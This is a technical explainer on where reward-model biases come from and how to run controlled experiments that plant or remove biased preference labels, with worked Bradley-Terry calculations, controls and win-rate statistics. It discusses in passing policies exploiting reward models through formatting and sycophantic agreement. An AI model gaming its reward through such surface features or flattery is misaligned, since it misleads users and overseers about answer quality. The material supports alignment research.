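# Controlled experiments that inject or remove biases in preference labels

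## Where a bias in a reward model can come from

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or another language model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then use the scores to improve the language model that the public talks to, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models often come to favour surface features such as length, bold text or agreement with the user. To find out why, some researchers add a bias of known size to the comparisons, or remove one, and then retrain the reward model.

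In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how bold text affects the scores of a public reward model, FsfairX-Llama-3-8B-v0.1. They collected 200 answers that contained bold text, removed only the bold formatting, and compared the scores of the two versions. Two answers that differ in only one feature form a matched pair, and the win rate is the share of matched pairs in which the answer with the feature scores higher. A reward model unaffected by bold should have a win rate near 50%. FsfairX's win rate was 95.5%, counting ties as half a win.

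Nobody knows whether the raters favored bold text as strongly as the reward model FsfairX does. FsfairX was trained on a dataset of 700,000 comparisons that merges many open collections, with labels from a mixture of sources. In one of those collections, UltraFeedback, the rater was GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues counted formats in the preferred and the rejected answers and judged the reward model's leanings consistent with the counts. But the raters may have picked the bold answers because those answers were better in some other way. Researchers probably can't ask them, because *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that outsiders have limited visibility into who annotates most reward datasets.

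### From comparisons to scores

The unit of training data is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the preferred answer. Most reward models connect these labels to scores through the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

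Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. A "bias towards bold" is therefore always a bias in score differences.

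Training usually starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. As Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe the standard recipe, developers replace the model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, and then adjust the model to make this loss small on average over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the preferred answer trails by two. Each training step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The formula doesn't include the reason for a label. If bold text helps predict the labels, scoring it higher lowers the loss, whatever the raters' reasons were. *From Constitutions to Control*, a 2026 paper on more readable reward models, also notes that labels indicate which response a rater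 preferred but not why.

There are three common ways to put preferences to work, and all three recur in the experiments.

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on the distance from the starting model (the KL divergence) keeps the policy from drifting too far.

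Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever raises that score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Under the KL penalty, a formula gives the best policy for a given reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) inverts this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitutes that reward into the Bradley-Terry model to get the training loss.

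All three can make a bias worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can raise its score more easily by changing its format than by improving its content. But in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue that optimisation can amplify a bias but not create one, so its source must lie in the learned reward. Their analysis assumes an idealised optimiser, which real training only approximates, but it is still a reason to examine the reward model first.

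### Four places where a bias can enter

The most obvious possible source is the raters' own judgement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which annotators tended to pick the longer answer, and others in which they favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for labels that favour agreement. A rater may find the supportive answer more pleasant, or may share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. In the second case, the labels favour agreement even though the rater is trying to reward truth, so a bias in the labels need not mean that raters like the feature itself.

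Careless errors in preference labels do less harm than biases that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish errors that scatter around a stable judgement, which tend to average out over many labels, from shifts that push many judgements in the same direction, which do not. They suggest that the strain of annotation work could cause such a shift, but present this as a hypothesis still to be tested. The distinction holds even without that hypothesis. The usual quality check, which measures how often raters agree, can miss shared biases because raters who lean the same way agree with one another.

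A bias can also come from the sample of answers that the raters saw, even if their judgement was perfect. Good answers may be long because a thorough answer takes more words, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as one root of the preference for length. As an invented example, suppose every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and the rater always picks the correct one and ignores format. Suppose also that 60% of the correct answers use bold text and only 30% of the wrong ones do, perhaps because stronger language models wrote the correct ones and also format more. Among the pairs in which exactly one answer has bold text, the bold answer is the correct one 78% of the time (0.42 out of 0.54), so the labels appear to favour bold text even though the rater ignored it.

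A reward model can then use bold as a stand-in for correctness. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) similarly describes length as a confounding factor that offers the reward model a shortcut. Relying on bold may not reduce accuracy on test data from the same source, where bold and correctness still go together, but it may fail once a policy starts adding bold to wrong answers.

A bias may also come from the pretrained model, because a reward model begins as a language model and keeps leanings that model had. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe a case from their earlier work. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model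 gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Because the labels were the same, they cannot explain the difference. A bias toward bold text could also come from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B-it, an instruction-tuned model of the family that appears in FsfairX's name, already writes a lot of bold text before they apply any preference training of their own.

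The remaining possible source is the training itself. Two features that predict the labels equally well may still end up with very different weights, because one is easier to learn. A model can detect bold text from a few asterisks, but judging whether a medical answer is correct takes knowledge that a small model may lack. Christian and colleagues refer to research on "simplicity bias", the tendency of the standard training method to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review related work on image classifiers, where the strength of a learned bias depended on model size, the amount of data and the length of training. None of that work concerns reward models, so it gives a reason to expect an effect but doesn't establish its size or even its direction. Training that stops early or uses few examples could just as well leave the reward model with a weaker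 bias than the labels have.

A bias can have more than one of these origins. If raters slightly prefer bold text, good answers in the sample also use it, and the base model already favors formatting, each would add to the reward model's bias toward bold text.

### Why existing data cannot separate them

Most people first look for a bias in preference labels by counting how often annotators chose answers with a given feature. In 2,500 pairs from the training data of several popular reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The annotators may have liked lists, but the result fits equally well if they were indifferent to lists and the answers with lists happened to be better.

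The standard remedy is to control for other features, for example by comparing only answers of equal length. This works only for measured features. The most important feature here is quality, and in most preference datasets the only measure of quality is the label, which may itself be biased.

Matched pairs solve part of the problem. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know how a reward model responds to positive or negative sentiment, using data in which the negative answers also contain more typos. Comparing average scores mixes the two effects, and could show a large effect of sentiment in a reward model that ignores sentiment. The paper instead defines the effect of a feature as the change in score when only that feature changes. The 95.5% win rate for bold text is close to a measurement of this kind, so it is reasonable to conclude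 that FsfairX responds to the bold itself. But the win rate would be the same whether the bias came from the labels or from the pretrained model.

Comparing existing reward models doesn't help much to find the source of a bias either. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a DPO model called Zephyr-Beta had a win rate for bold text of 37.5%, far below that of FsfairX. The two models differ in their labels, the answers the raters saw, the pretrained model and the training method, and any of these could account for the gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited new raters and showed them 100 matched pairs for each feature, but this measures the preferences of the new raters. The original raters may have been different people with different instructions, and they saw the feature mixed in with everything else in an ordinary answer.

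Changing preference labels in a controlled experiment can show whether they cause a bias. An experimenter trains a reward model on a set of preference pairs, then changes only the labels, for example so that the bold answer wins more often, and trains a second reward model. Both runs start from the same pretrained model and use the same prompts, answers and settings, so they share any influence from the pretrained model or the sample of answers. If the second reward model favours bold text more than the first, and by more than the ordinary variation between training runs, the change in the labels caused the difference. A preference for a chosen feature that the experimenter deliberately puts into the training pairs is called a planted bias, and the feature is its marker. Some designs add new pairs and leave the old labels alone, which changes the sample slightly. Experimenters also need to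 choose the marker and controls carefully, because a marker that the pretrained model already favours would make the result harder to interpret.

Controlled experiments can also isolate the other origins of a bias. Christian and colleagues isolated the effect of the pretrained model by training reward models from Llama and from Gemma with the same preference data and settings, so that only the starting point differed. To isolate the effect of the sample, an experimenter can leave the raters' judgements unchanged and vary how often the feature appears in the better answer. The effect of training is harder to isolate because there is no run without training to compare with. It appears as a difference between the size of the bias that went in and the size that came out, and the experimenter knows the first only by having injected the bias.

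### Copying, amplification and attenuation

That comparison has three possible results. In faithful copying, the reward model's preference for the feature is as strong as the preference in the labels, measured on the same scale. In amplification it is stronger, and in attenuation it is weaker.

These outcomes call for different remedies. If reward models reproduce a bias in the labels at the same strength, then cleaning up the labels is enough, and a strong bias in the reward model is evidence of a strong bias in the data. If they amplify it, a bias too slight to notice in the labels could still do damage, and an audit of the raters could miss it. If they weaken it, small labelling biases are less of a worry, and a strong bias in the reward model may come from the pretrained model.

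"Amplification" has a second meaning in this literature. Shapira and colleagues use the term when a policy trained or filtered against a reward model shows more of the unwanted behaviour than it did before. This can happen even when the reward model matches its labels exactly, because selecting for high scores favours anything that raises the score.

The gap between FsfairX's 95.5% win rate and a figure like the 65.5% for lists doesn't show amplification, because the two numbers aren't on the same scale. They concern different features and different datasets, and they also come from different kinds of comparison. In a matched pair, only the feature differs, so even a tiny bonus for bold text is enough to decide nearly every comparison. A rater choosing between two ordinary answers has many other differences to weigh.

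## How to design an experiment that plants a bias

Most published experiments that plant a bias follow similar steps. The experimenter chooses a clean set of preference pairs and a marker, puts the marker into some of the pairs, trains a reward model, tests it on matched pairs, and repeats the process with larger and smaller doses of the marker.

Suppose a team has 10,000 preference pairs and uses the sentence "I hope that clears it up." at the end of an answer as its marker. The sentence adds no information, so a careful rater would have no reason to prefer an answer that has it.

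### The base set

The base set is the preference data before the bias is added. Its labels should track quality as closely as possible, and it should not already contain the marker.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) heavily filtered PKU-SafeRLHF before planting a small blue diamond emoji. In this public dataset, annotators judged separately which answer was safer and which was better. The researchers kept a pair only if exactly one answer was safe, annotators chose that answer on both questions, the same language model wrote both answers, and neither answer already contained the diamond. Taking both answers from the same model matters because one model's writing habits could otherwise predict the label. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler filter for their format experiments, keeping only pairs whose quality scores differed by more than 1.0 and deleting samples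 that contained the formats they meant to plant.

A base set can also contain markers that nobody intended. *RM-R1* (2025), which describes a method for reward models that reason before they judge, reports an example from Skywork, a popular collection of about 80,000 pairs. In one of Skywork's sources, the rejected answers consistently contained a stray chat-formatting token and the accepted answers did not. The rejected answers also ran over several turns of conversation, while the accepted ones typically had a single turn. The researchers dropped the source. A reward model could get every pair in it right by looking for the token, so if a team planted its own marker there, the experiment would measure how the two markers compete.

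Even well-filtered labels are somebody's judgement, so some experimenters build data whose quality they know exactly. In a second task, Moya and colleagues had a model recommend one of two invented hotels. A formula based mostly on price, distance and star rating gave each hotel a value, and the hotel with the higher value always won. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses an existing reward model trained on human preferences as the true standard. This gives natural text and a known source of labels, but the standard may have its own biases, such as scoring longer responses higher.

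In the invented example, the team searches its 10,000 pairs for the closing sentence and replaces the few pairs that contain it. It should also count similar endings such as "Hope this helps!" and check how often they appear in the preferred answer, because a reward model may not distinguish them from the closing sentence.

### The marker and how easily a model can detect it

A fixed sentence is the easiest marker to insert and remove, but it may not represent the bias the team cares about. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, simulated sycophancy by adding the prefix "Yes, you are right." to answers. A reward model trained on those pairs may have learned to reward agreement in general or only those four words, so the experiment provides stronger evidence about the phrase than about sycophancy.

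Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, when they studied how language models represent praise internally. They varied the sentence structure and adjectives of the praise they inserted, and paraphrased it. They also added neutral phrases that resemble praise, such as "perfectly adequate". An experimenter who wants to plant a liking for praise could take the same precautions, but the marker would then be harder to detect and to delete cleanly.

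Experimenters can vary how easily a model can detect the marker, which probably affects how fast a reward model picks up the bias. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that, in the model Qwen3-30B, a linear test on the internal activations could pick out praise by the eighth layer. A similar test could separate agreement with a true claim from agreement with a false claim almost perfectly only in layers 20 to 30. This suggests that praise and false agreement are not equally easy targets, although the layer at which a feature becomes readable doesn't measure how quickly a reward model would learn to use it. In the invented example, the team could make detection harder in stages by moving from one fixed sentence to fifty paraphrases of it, and then to a friendly tone with no fixed wording.

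### Prevalence and consistency

Next the team decides how many pairs will contain the marker. A mixed pair has the marker in exactly one of its two answers. Prevalence is the share of all training pairs that are mixed, and consistency is the share of mixed pairs in which the marked answer is preferred. If 1,000 of the 10,000 training pairs are mixed, prevalence is 10%. If the marked answer is preferred in 800 of those 1,000 pairs, consistency is 80%.

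Li and colleagues added a prefix to answers in 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs in a dataset called HelpSteer3. They also varied the prefix's consistency, meaning the probability that it was in the preferred answer, between 30%, 50% and 70%, which gives nine combinations. Shapira and colleagues use a formal measure related to consistency, a "mixed-pair bias statistic", to predict whether the learned reward will favour agreement.

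Papers often describe a planted bias as a percentage of biased data. A figure like "1% biased data" gives only the prevalence. These are four doses the team could choose:

| Mixed pairs out of 10,000 | Prevalence | Consistency | Marked answer preferred | Marked answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 75% | 75 | 25 |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 55% | 550 | 450 |

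The team could call any dose with 100 mixed pairs "1% biased data", even though at 50% consistency the labels don't favor the sentence. In the dose with 1,000 mixed pairs, the marked answer wins 100 more pairs than it loses, the same margin as in the dose with 100% consistency, but it still loses 450 pairs.

The percentage also leaves out what else differs within a mixed pair. Zhang and colleagues planted formats with pairs whose two answers were identical except for the format, and the formatted answer always won. If the preferred answer leads by d points, the training loss pushes to widen that lead with strength 1 − σ(d). Answers that differ only in format start level, so the push is 0.5, and all of it goes to the format. In an ordinary pair where the better answer already leads by three points on quality, the push is about 0.05. At that point in training, one pair that differs only in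 format raises the format's score about as much as ten ordinary pairs.

### How closely the marker goes along with quality

Two experiments with the same prevalence and consistency can still put very different pressure on the reward model. If the original labels are all correct, a team that wants 1,000 mixed pairs at 80% consistency can get them in two ways.

An experiment can plant a bias without changing any labels by adding the same sentence to the preferred answer in 800 pairs and to the rejected answer in 200. Every label is still right, but the sentence now appears more often in the better answers. A reward model that judges quality perfectly would predict all 1,000 labels without using the sentence.

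The experiment can instead add the sentence by coin flip, so that 500 of the better answers and 500 of the worse ones have it, and then reverse the label in 300 of the pairs where the marked answer lost. The marked answer again wins 800 times, but now the sentence is unrelated to quality, and 300 labels are wrong. A perfect judge of quality would correctly predict only 700 of the 1,000 labels, while a model that looked only at the sentence would correctly predict 800. A reward model therefore has to use the sentence to fit the labels well.

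Li and colleagues and Moya and colleagues both moved the marker and left the labels unchanged. In the emoji task, the safe answer always won. It received the larger number of diamonds with 95% probability, and otherwise the answer with more diamonds was chosen at random. The marker's consistency was therefore 97.5%, if having more diamonds counts as the feature. Moya and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial numerical data, where they could separate two ways an irrelevant feature becomes predictive. One parameter made the irrelevant features follow the true value directly. Another made the random noise in the irrelevant features follow the noise in the relevant ones, so that an irrelevant feature could gain predictive power from a relevant one.

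### Inserting a marker or relabelling by a rule

The methods described so far insert a marker into the text. An experimenter can also leave the answers unchanged and change only the labels by a rule, such as marking the longer answer as preferred with probability p. Both approaches also change something other than the bias.

Inserting a marker can change other features of the text. In the invented example, the added sentence makes marked answers six words longer, so the team has also planted a small length bias. The team can correct for this by ending the other answer with a neutral sentence of the same length. The marker may also read oddly in some places, such as after a refusal or a block of code, which could lower the score for reasons unrelated to the marker. Moya and colleagues spread their diamonds evenly at the ends of paragraphs, lines, sentences or clauses, and kept them out of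 code and web addresses.

Relabelling keeps the text natural but changes some of the raters' labels. Suppose the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 pairs, and the team ignores those labels and assigns new ones that favour the longer answer with probability 80%. On average, 440 labels change, and none of the 1,000 new labels contains any information about quality beyond what length gives. The team could instead reverse only labels where the shorter answer had won, until the longer answer wins 800 times. This changes 200 labels and leaves the other 800 as the raters gave them.

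Length also makes prevalence hard to control. Almost every pair has a longer answer, so almost every pair is a mixed pair, including the 9,000 that the team did not touch. Relabelling 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs raises the longer answer's share of wins only from 60% to 62%. To plant a strong length bias, the team has to relabel most of the data, which loses much of the information about quality. Longer answers tend to have more lists and detail, so the rule plants a bias toward those too.

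A unique marker is better for measuring how precisely a reward model copies the labels, while relabelling is more informative about features that occur in real answers. Neither method reproduces how human raters come to favour a feature, since raters rarely follow a fixed probability.

### Control runs

The simplest control is a model trained on the base set as it is, but that model is often not neutral. Even after Zhang and colleagues deleted the samples with bold text from their baseline data, the reward model's win rate for bold was 57.5%.

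Li and colleagues report another unmodified run that is hard to interpret. They trained a standard reward model on the Skywork collection, where the rejected answers are longer on average than the preferred ones (707 tokens against 623, counting the prompt). On a separate benchmark, the model's scores still rose with length (a correlation of 0.53). They concluded that standard training picks up a "longer is better" rule even when the labels contain no such preference. That may be true, but the averages don't establish it. Skywork includes the multi-turn rejected answers described in *RM-R1*, which could raise the average length of rejected answers even if raters favoured longer answers everywhere else. The benchmark also compared ordinary answers, and the longer ones may have been better. An unmodified run is most useful when the experimenter measures it on the same matched pairs as every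 other run.

Another control adds the marker with no preference attached. In the invented example, the team puts its sentence into 1,000 pairs and flips a coin to decide which answer gets it, so consistency is 50%. This run tests whether the mere presence of the sentence, or the change in the text, affects the scores. But if the pretrained model already favored friendly endings, training on pairs in which the ending makes no difference will tend to remove that preference. Moya and colleagues use this effect as a remedy by adding pairs that differ only in the irrelevant feature and picking the winner at random. The random run therefore measures the bias that remains after this training, which can differ from the inherited bias measured in the unmodified run.

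An experiment that relabels pairs needs its own noise control. Choosing the winners with a fair coin would lower the longer answer's share of wins in those pairs from 60% to 50%, which would change the bias as well as add noise. The team should instead let the longer answer win with 60% probability. This flips about 480 labels, close to the 440 in the biased run, and keeps the preference for length the same. If reward model accuracy drops equally in both runs, the noise caused the drop.

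In a reversed run, the marked answer usually loses, for example winning 20% of comparisons instead of 80%. If the reward model simply follows the labels, the planted sentence should lower an answer's score about as much as it raised it in the original run. If the model learns the increase easily but the decrease poorly, something other than the labels is contributing, most likely the pretrained model.

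All of these runs vary by chance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a new random seed changes only the starting values of the reward model's final layer and the order in which it sees the data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data from a shared foundation scored the same answers quite differently. The average variance was above 4, a standard deviation of about two points. The score differences between accepted and rejected answers also varied substantially, so the models did not differ only by a constant shift in score. Averages over many matched pairs will vary less than single scores, but a team that trains one reward model per dose cannot tell a small effect from chance variation.

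Repeating the experiment with new seeds on one pretrained model understates how much the results vary. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), reward models from different pretraining runs agreed less in their rankings than reward models from the same run, and the gap appeared on answers unlike the training data. A team should use at least two pretrained models, preferably from different families, because one can favor a marker that the other does not.

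The number of runs grows quickly. If the team tries prevalences of 1%, 5% and 20% and consistencies of 20%, 50% and 80%, it has nine datasets, including the random and reversed controls. The unmodified dataset makes ten, and training on all ten with three seeds for each of two pretrained models takes 60 runs.

### Making matched pairs

The team now needs matched pairs to test each reward model. These are easy to make for the closing sentence. The team takes answers to prompts outside the training set and scores each one with and without the sentence. Moya and colleagues chose diamonds as their marker, so pairs can also be made by removing it, since deleting every diamond restores the original text exactly.

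Whether an experiment adds or removes a feature affects what it measures. Zhang and colleagues deleted bold text, so they measured its effect in answers where a model had used it. Adding bold to plain answers would measure its effect where the model had not used it. Reber and colleagues treat these as separate quantities and warn that they can differ greatly.

The win rate also doesn't measure the size of the preference. If the sentence raises every answer's score by 0.1 points, the win rate is 100%, but the Bradley-Terry model gives the marked answer only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. The team should also record the average score difference, because it can compare that number, unlike the win rate, with the consistency of the labels.

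Some experiments test accuracy on ordinary pairs instead. Li and colleagues added their prefix to the rejected answers of a clean test set and measured how often the reward model still preferred the better answer. This is closer to the harm people worry about, but the result depends on the test set. A reward model that gives the prefix one point will fail only on pairs where the better answer leads by less than one point, so an easy test set makes it look unbiased. Moya and colleagues reverse the diamonds in one test, so that the safe answer usually has fewer, but they point out that a model that has learned to penalize diamonds can also score well on it. They therefore also test on pairs in which a coin flip decides which answer gets more diamonds, where either favoring or penalizing diamonds lowers accuracy.

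### Why a rewrite changes more than the target

Length, tone and vagueness aren't confined to one string that can be deleted, so experimenters ask a language model to rewrite the answer. The rewrite usually changes other things too. In an example about length from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging and cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day, and cortisol levels. If a reward model scores the long version higher, the cause may be its length or the extra facts.

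Reber and colleagues built their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), to cancel changes that come from the act of rewriting. They never compare a rewrite with the original. They rewrite the answer to switch the feature, then rewrite the result to switch it back, and compare the two rewrites. Write Re(y, 0) for a rewrite of answer y without the feature and Re(y, 1) for a rewrite with it. For an answer that starts with the feature, the estimate is

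r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

and for an answer that starts without it

r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average difference in score over many answers estimates the feature's effect on the score. The rewriter produced both texts being compared, so its other changes, such as tidier grammar, affect both scores and cancel out.

Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, a feature that should not itself affect the score. In one example, the original review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again, without the typos, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives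 an effect of zero. Across the whole set, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew with the share of misspelled words, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60.

The proof that RATE gives the right average assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. Fixing typos satisfies the first assumption, because GPT-4o does it in both directions. Changing length probably doesn't, since lengthening an answer adds facts and shortening it drops them. The effect of the extra facts then stays in the score difference however many times the answer is rewritten. Reber and colleagues also say that nobody can check a rewrite against a true counterfactual, so someone still has to read a sample of rewrites and judge them.

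For features like these, 50% may also be the wrong neutral point. A list can make an answer easier to read, so a good reward model might prefer it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared the reward model with the majority view of three raters on each matched pair. A planted marker with no content avoids this problem, which is another reason to start with one.

### How precise a win rate is

A win rate is a proportion from a limited sample, so it has a standard error of

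√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the win rate and n is the number of matched pairs. With 200 pairs, the number Zhang and colleagues used for each format, and a win rate near 50%, this is about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval is therefore about seven points on either side. At a win rate of 90% the standard error falls to 2.1 points. With 100 pairs it is five points near 50%, and getting it down to one point takes 2,500 pairs.

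The 57.5% for bold text in Zhang and colleagues' unmodified run is just over two standard errors above 50%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 64%. They call this a significant bias, and it may be, but a single run with 200 pairs is weak evidence. The standard error of the difference between two reward models is about five points if each is tested on its own 200 pairs. It is usually smaller if both are tested on the same pairs, because a pair that is unusual for one model tends to be unusual for the other.

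Scoring another thousand matched pairs takes far less computing than training another reward model, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. Suppose a team trains three reward models on the same dose with different seeds, and their win rates are 62%, 65% and 71%. A 95% interval that treats each run as one observation extends about 11 points either side of the 66% mean. With five runs and the same spread, it would extend about six points. Moya and colleagues compute this kind of interval across seeds. If computing is limited, the team should usually add seeds before adding doses.

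## What a reward model should learn from a bias of known size

To tell whether a reward model has strengthened or weakened a planted bias, an experimenter has to know what score difference would reproduce the bias exactly. The Bradley-Terry model provides this by converting the share of comparisons an answer wins into a difference in score.

### The benchmark when answers are otherwise equal

Suppose the two answers in every mixed pair are equally good, and the marked answer wins 65% of these pairs. Let g be the number of points that the reward model adds to an answer's score when the marker is present. The model then predicts that the marked answer wins with probability σ(g), and its average loss on these pairs is

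loss = −0.65 · log σ(g) − 0.35 · log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this loss with respect to g is σ(g) − 0.65. While the prediction is below 65%, raising g lowers the loss, and above 65% raising g increases it. The loss is lowest where the prediction equals the share in the labels, which gives

g = ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

This number is the log-odds of a win, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. By the same formula, a consistency of 55% gives a gap of 0.20, 80% gives 1.39 and 95% gives 2.94. A reward model that has copied the labels faithfully shows this gap, on average, between its scores for the two answers in a matched pair. A larger gap means the model has amplified the bias, and a smaller one means it has attenuated it.

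Percentages are a poor scale for this comparison because the conversion from percentages to reward scores isn't linear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this conversion to estimate the effect of a small shift among raters. In their illustration, strain affects a fifth of the labels and makes those labels 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain kind of answer. The overall preference for that kind of answer rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to its score. A rise from 90% to 93% would add 0.39.

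Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula, so 100 mixed pairs and 1,000 mixed pairs have the same benchmark if their consistency is the same. With fewer pairs, though, the actual consistency is more likely to be far from the intended one. If a team labels 100 pairs by giving the marked answer a 65% chance of winning each time, the share it actually wins could easily be 56% or 74%, which would make the benchmark 0.24 or 1.05. The team should calculate the benchmark from the labels it ended up with.

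A marker that always wins provides no benchmark for the reward gap, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. The gap grows for as long as training continues, and its final size depends mostly on when the experimenter stops. In the format experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the formatted answer won every planted pair, so the results can show that a small number of pairs is enough to create a bias, but not whether the reward model copied or amplified it.

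### Why a win rate can make copying look like amplification

A reward model that has copied the 65% preference exactly gives every marked answer 0.62 extra points. Its win rate is 100%, because a win rate ignores the size of the score difference. An experimenter who compared this 100% with the 65% in the labels would report strong amplification, although the model still predicts that raters would choose the marked answer 65% of the time.

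In real reward models, the bonus for a marker varies from answer to answer, so the win rate depends on the size of the average bonus relative to its variation. If the bonus averages 0.62 and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the win rate is 89%. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 73%. An average bonus of only 0.04, the benchmark for labels that favour the marker 51% of the time, produces a win rate of 98% if the standard deviation is 0.02.

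The same effect occurs in ordinary classifiers. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even a classifier making the best possible predictions can amplify a bias, and that this may be unavoidable when the features predict the class less well than the base rates do. In the extreme case, the features carry no information. If 65% of the examples belong to one class, the most accurate classifier then predicts that class every time, so the class makes up 65% of the labels but 100% of the predictions.

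A better measure is the average probability across matched pairs, calculated by applying σ to each pair's score difference. The copying model gets 65% on this measure, which is on the same scale as the labels.

The same care applies when people judge the matched pairs, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison with the majority view of three raters. If each rater independently favours the marker 65% of the time, the majority favours it 72% of the time, but a reward model that had copied these raters perfectly would favour it in 100% of pairs. Comparing the share of individual votes with the reward model's average predicted probability would remove this gap.

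Converting scores to probabilities works only if the scores are on the right scale. A reward model that has trained for too long may be overconfident. For example, answers that it gives an 88% chance of winning may win only 75% of the time. All its score differences are then too large, including the bonus it gives the marker. An experimenter can check for overconfidence on ordinary held-out pairs before interpreting the size of that bonus.

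### When the answers also differ in quality

Raters rarely compare two equally good answers. Suppose quality adds 2 to the log-odds of the better answer, the marker still adds 0.62, and a coin flip decides which answer has the marker. When the marked answer is better, its log-odds are 2.62 and it wins 93% of the time. When it is worse, its log-odds are −1.38 and it wins 20% of the time. Overall, the marked answer wins about 57% of the time, although the raters' liking for the marker hasn't changed.

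A reward model that judges quality correctly will learn the full 0.62, because only that value fits both the 93% and the 20%. It then predicts 65% on matched pairs, compared with 57% in the raw labels. The model has still copied the labels faithfully, without amplifying the bias. The raw figure is lower because it includes lopsided comparisons, where a bonus of 0.62 has less effect than in close ones.

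A reward model that can't detect quality will learn something else. To that model all the mixed pairs look alike, and in 57% of them the marked answer wins, so the best gap is ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.27. This is attenuation, and it grows with the size of the quality difference:

| Log-odds effect of quality | Marked answer wins when better | Marked answer wins when worse | Marked answer wins overall | Gap learned without detecting quality |
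|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 83% | 41% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 93% | 20% | 57% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 99% | 3% | 51% | 0.05 |

A reward model with perfect judgement would learn a gap of 0.62 in every row. Most real models fall between perfect judgement and no ability to detect quality. With a quality effect of 2, a model that detects quality in a random half of the pairs and gives the marker the same bonus in every pair would learn a gap of about 0.37.

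These results depend on the coin flip. Suppose instead that the marked answer is the better one in 70% of mixed pairs. If the raters still like the marker, the marked answer now wins 71% of the time, and a reward model that can't detect quality learns a gap of 0.91. The raters' liking for the marker accounts for only 0.62 of that gap, so the model has amplified the bias by attributing some of the effect of quality to the marker.

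Raters who ignore the marker can produce the same kind of error. If the marker is on the better answer in 70% of pairs, the marked answer wins 65% of the time through quality alone. A reward model that can't detect quality then learns a gap of 0.63 between marked and unmarked answers, when the correct gap is zero. It would learn almost exactly the same gap from raters who liked the marker and compared equally good answers.

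The two errors can also cancel. If raters favor the marker by 0.62 and it falls on the better answer in 61% of mixed pairs, a model that can't detect quality learns about 0.62. Its gap matches the benchmark, but partly for the wrong reasons. Placing the marker by coin flip rules this out, because the marker is then unrelated to quality.

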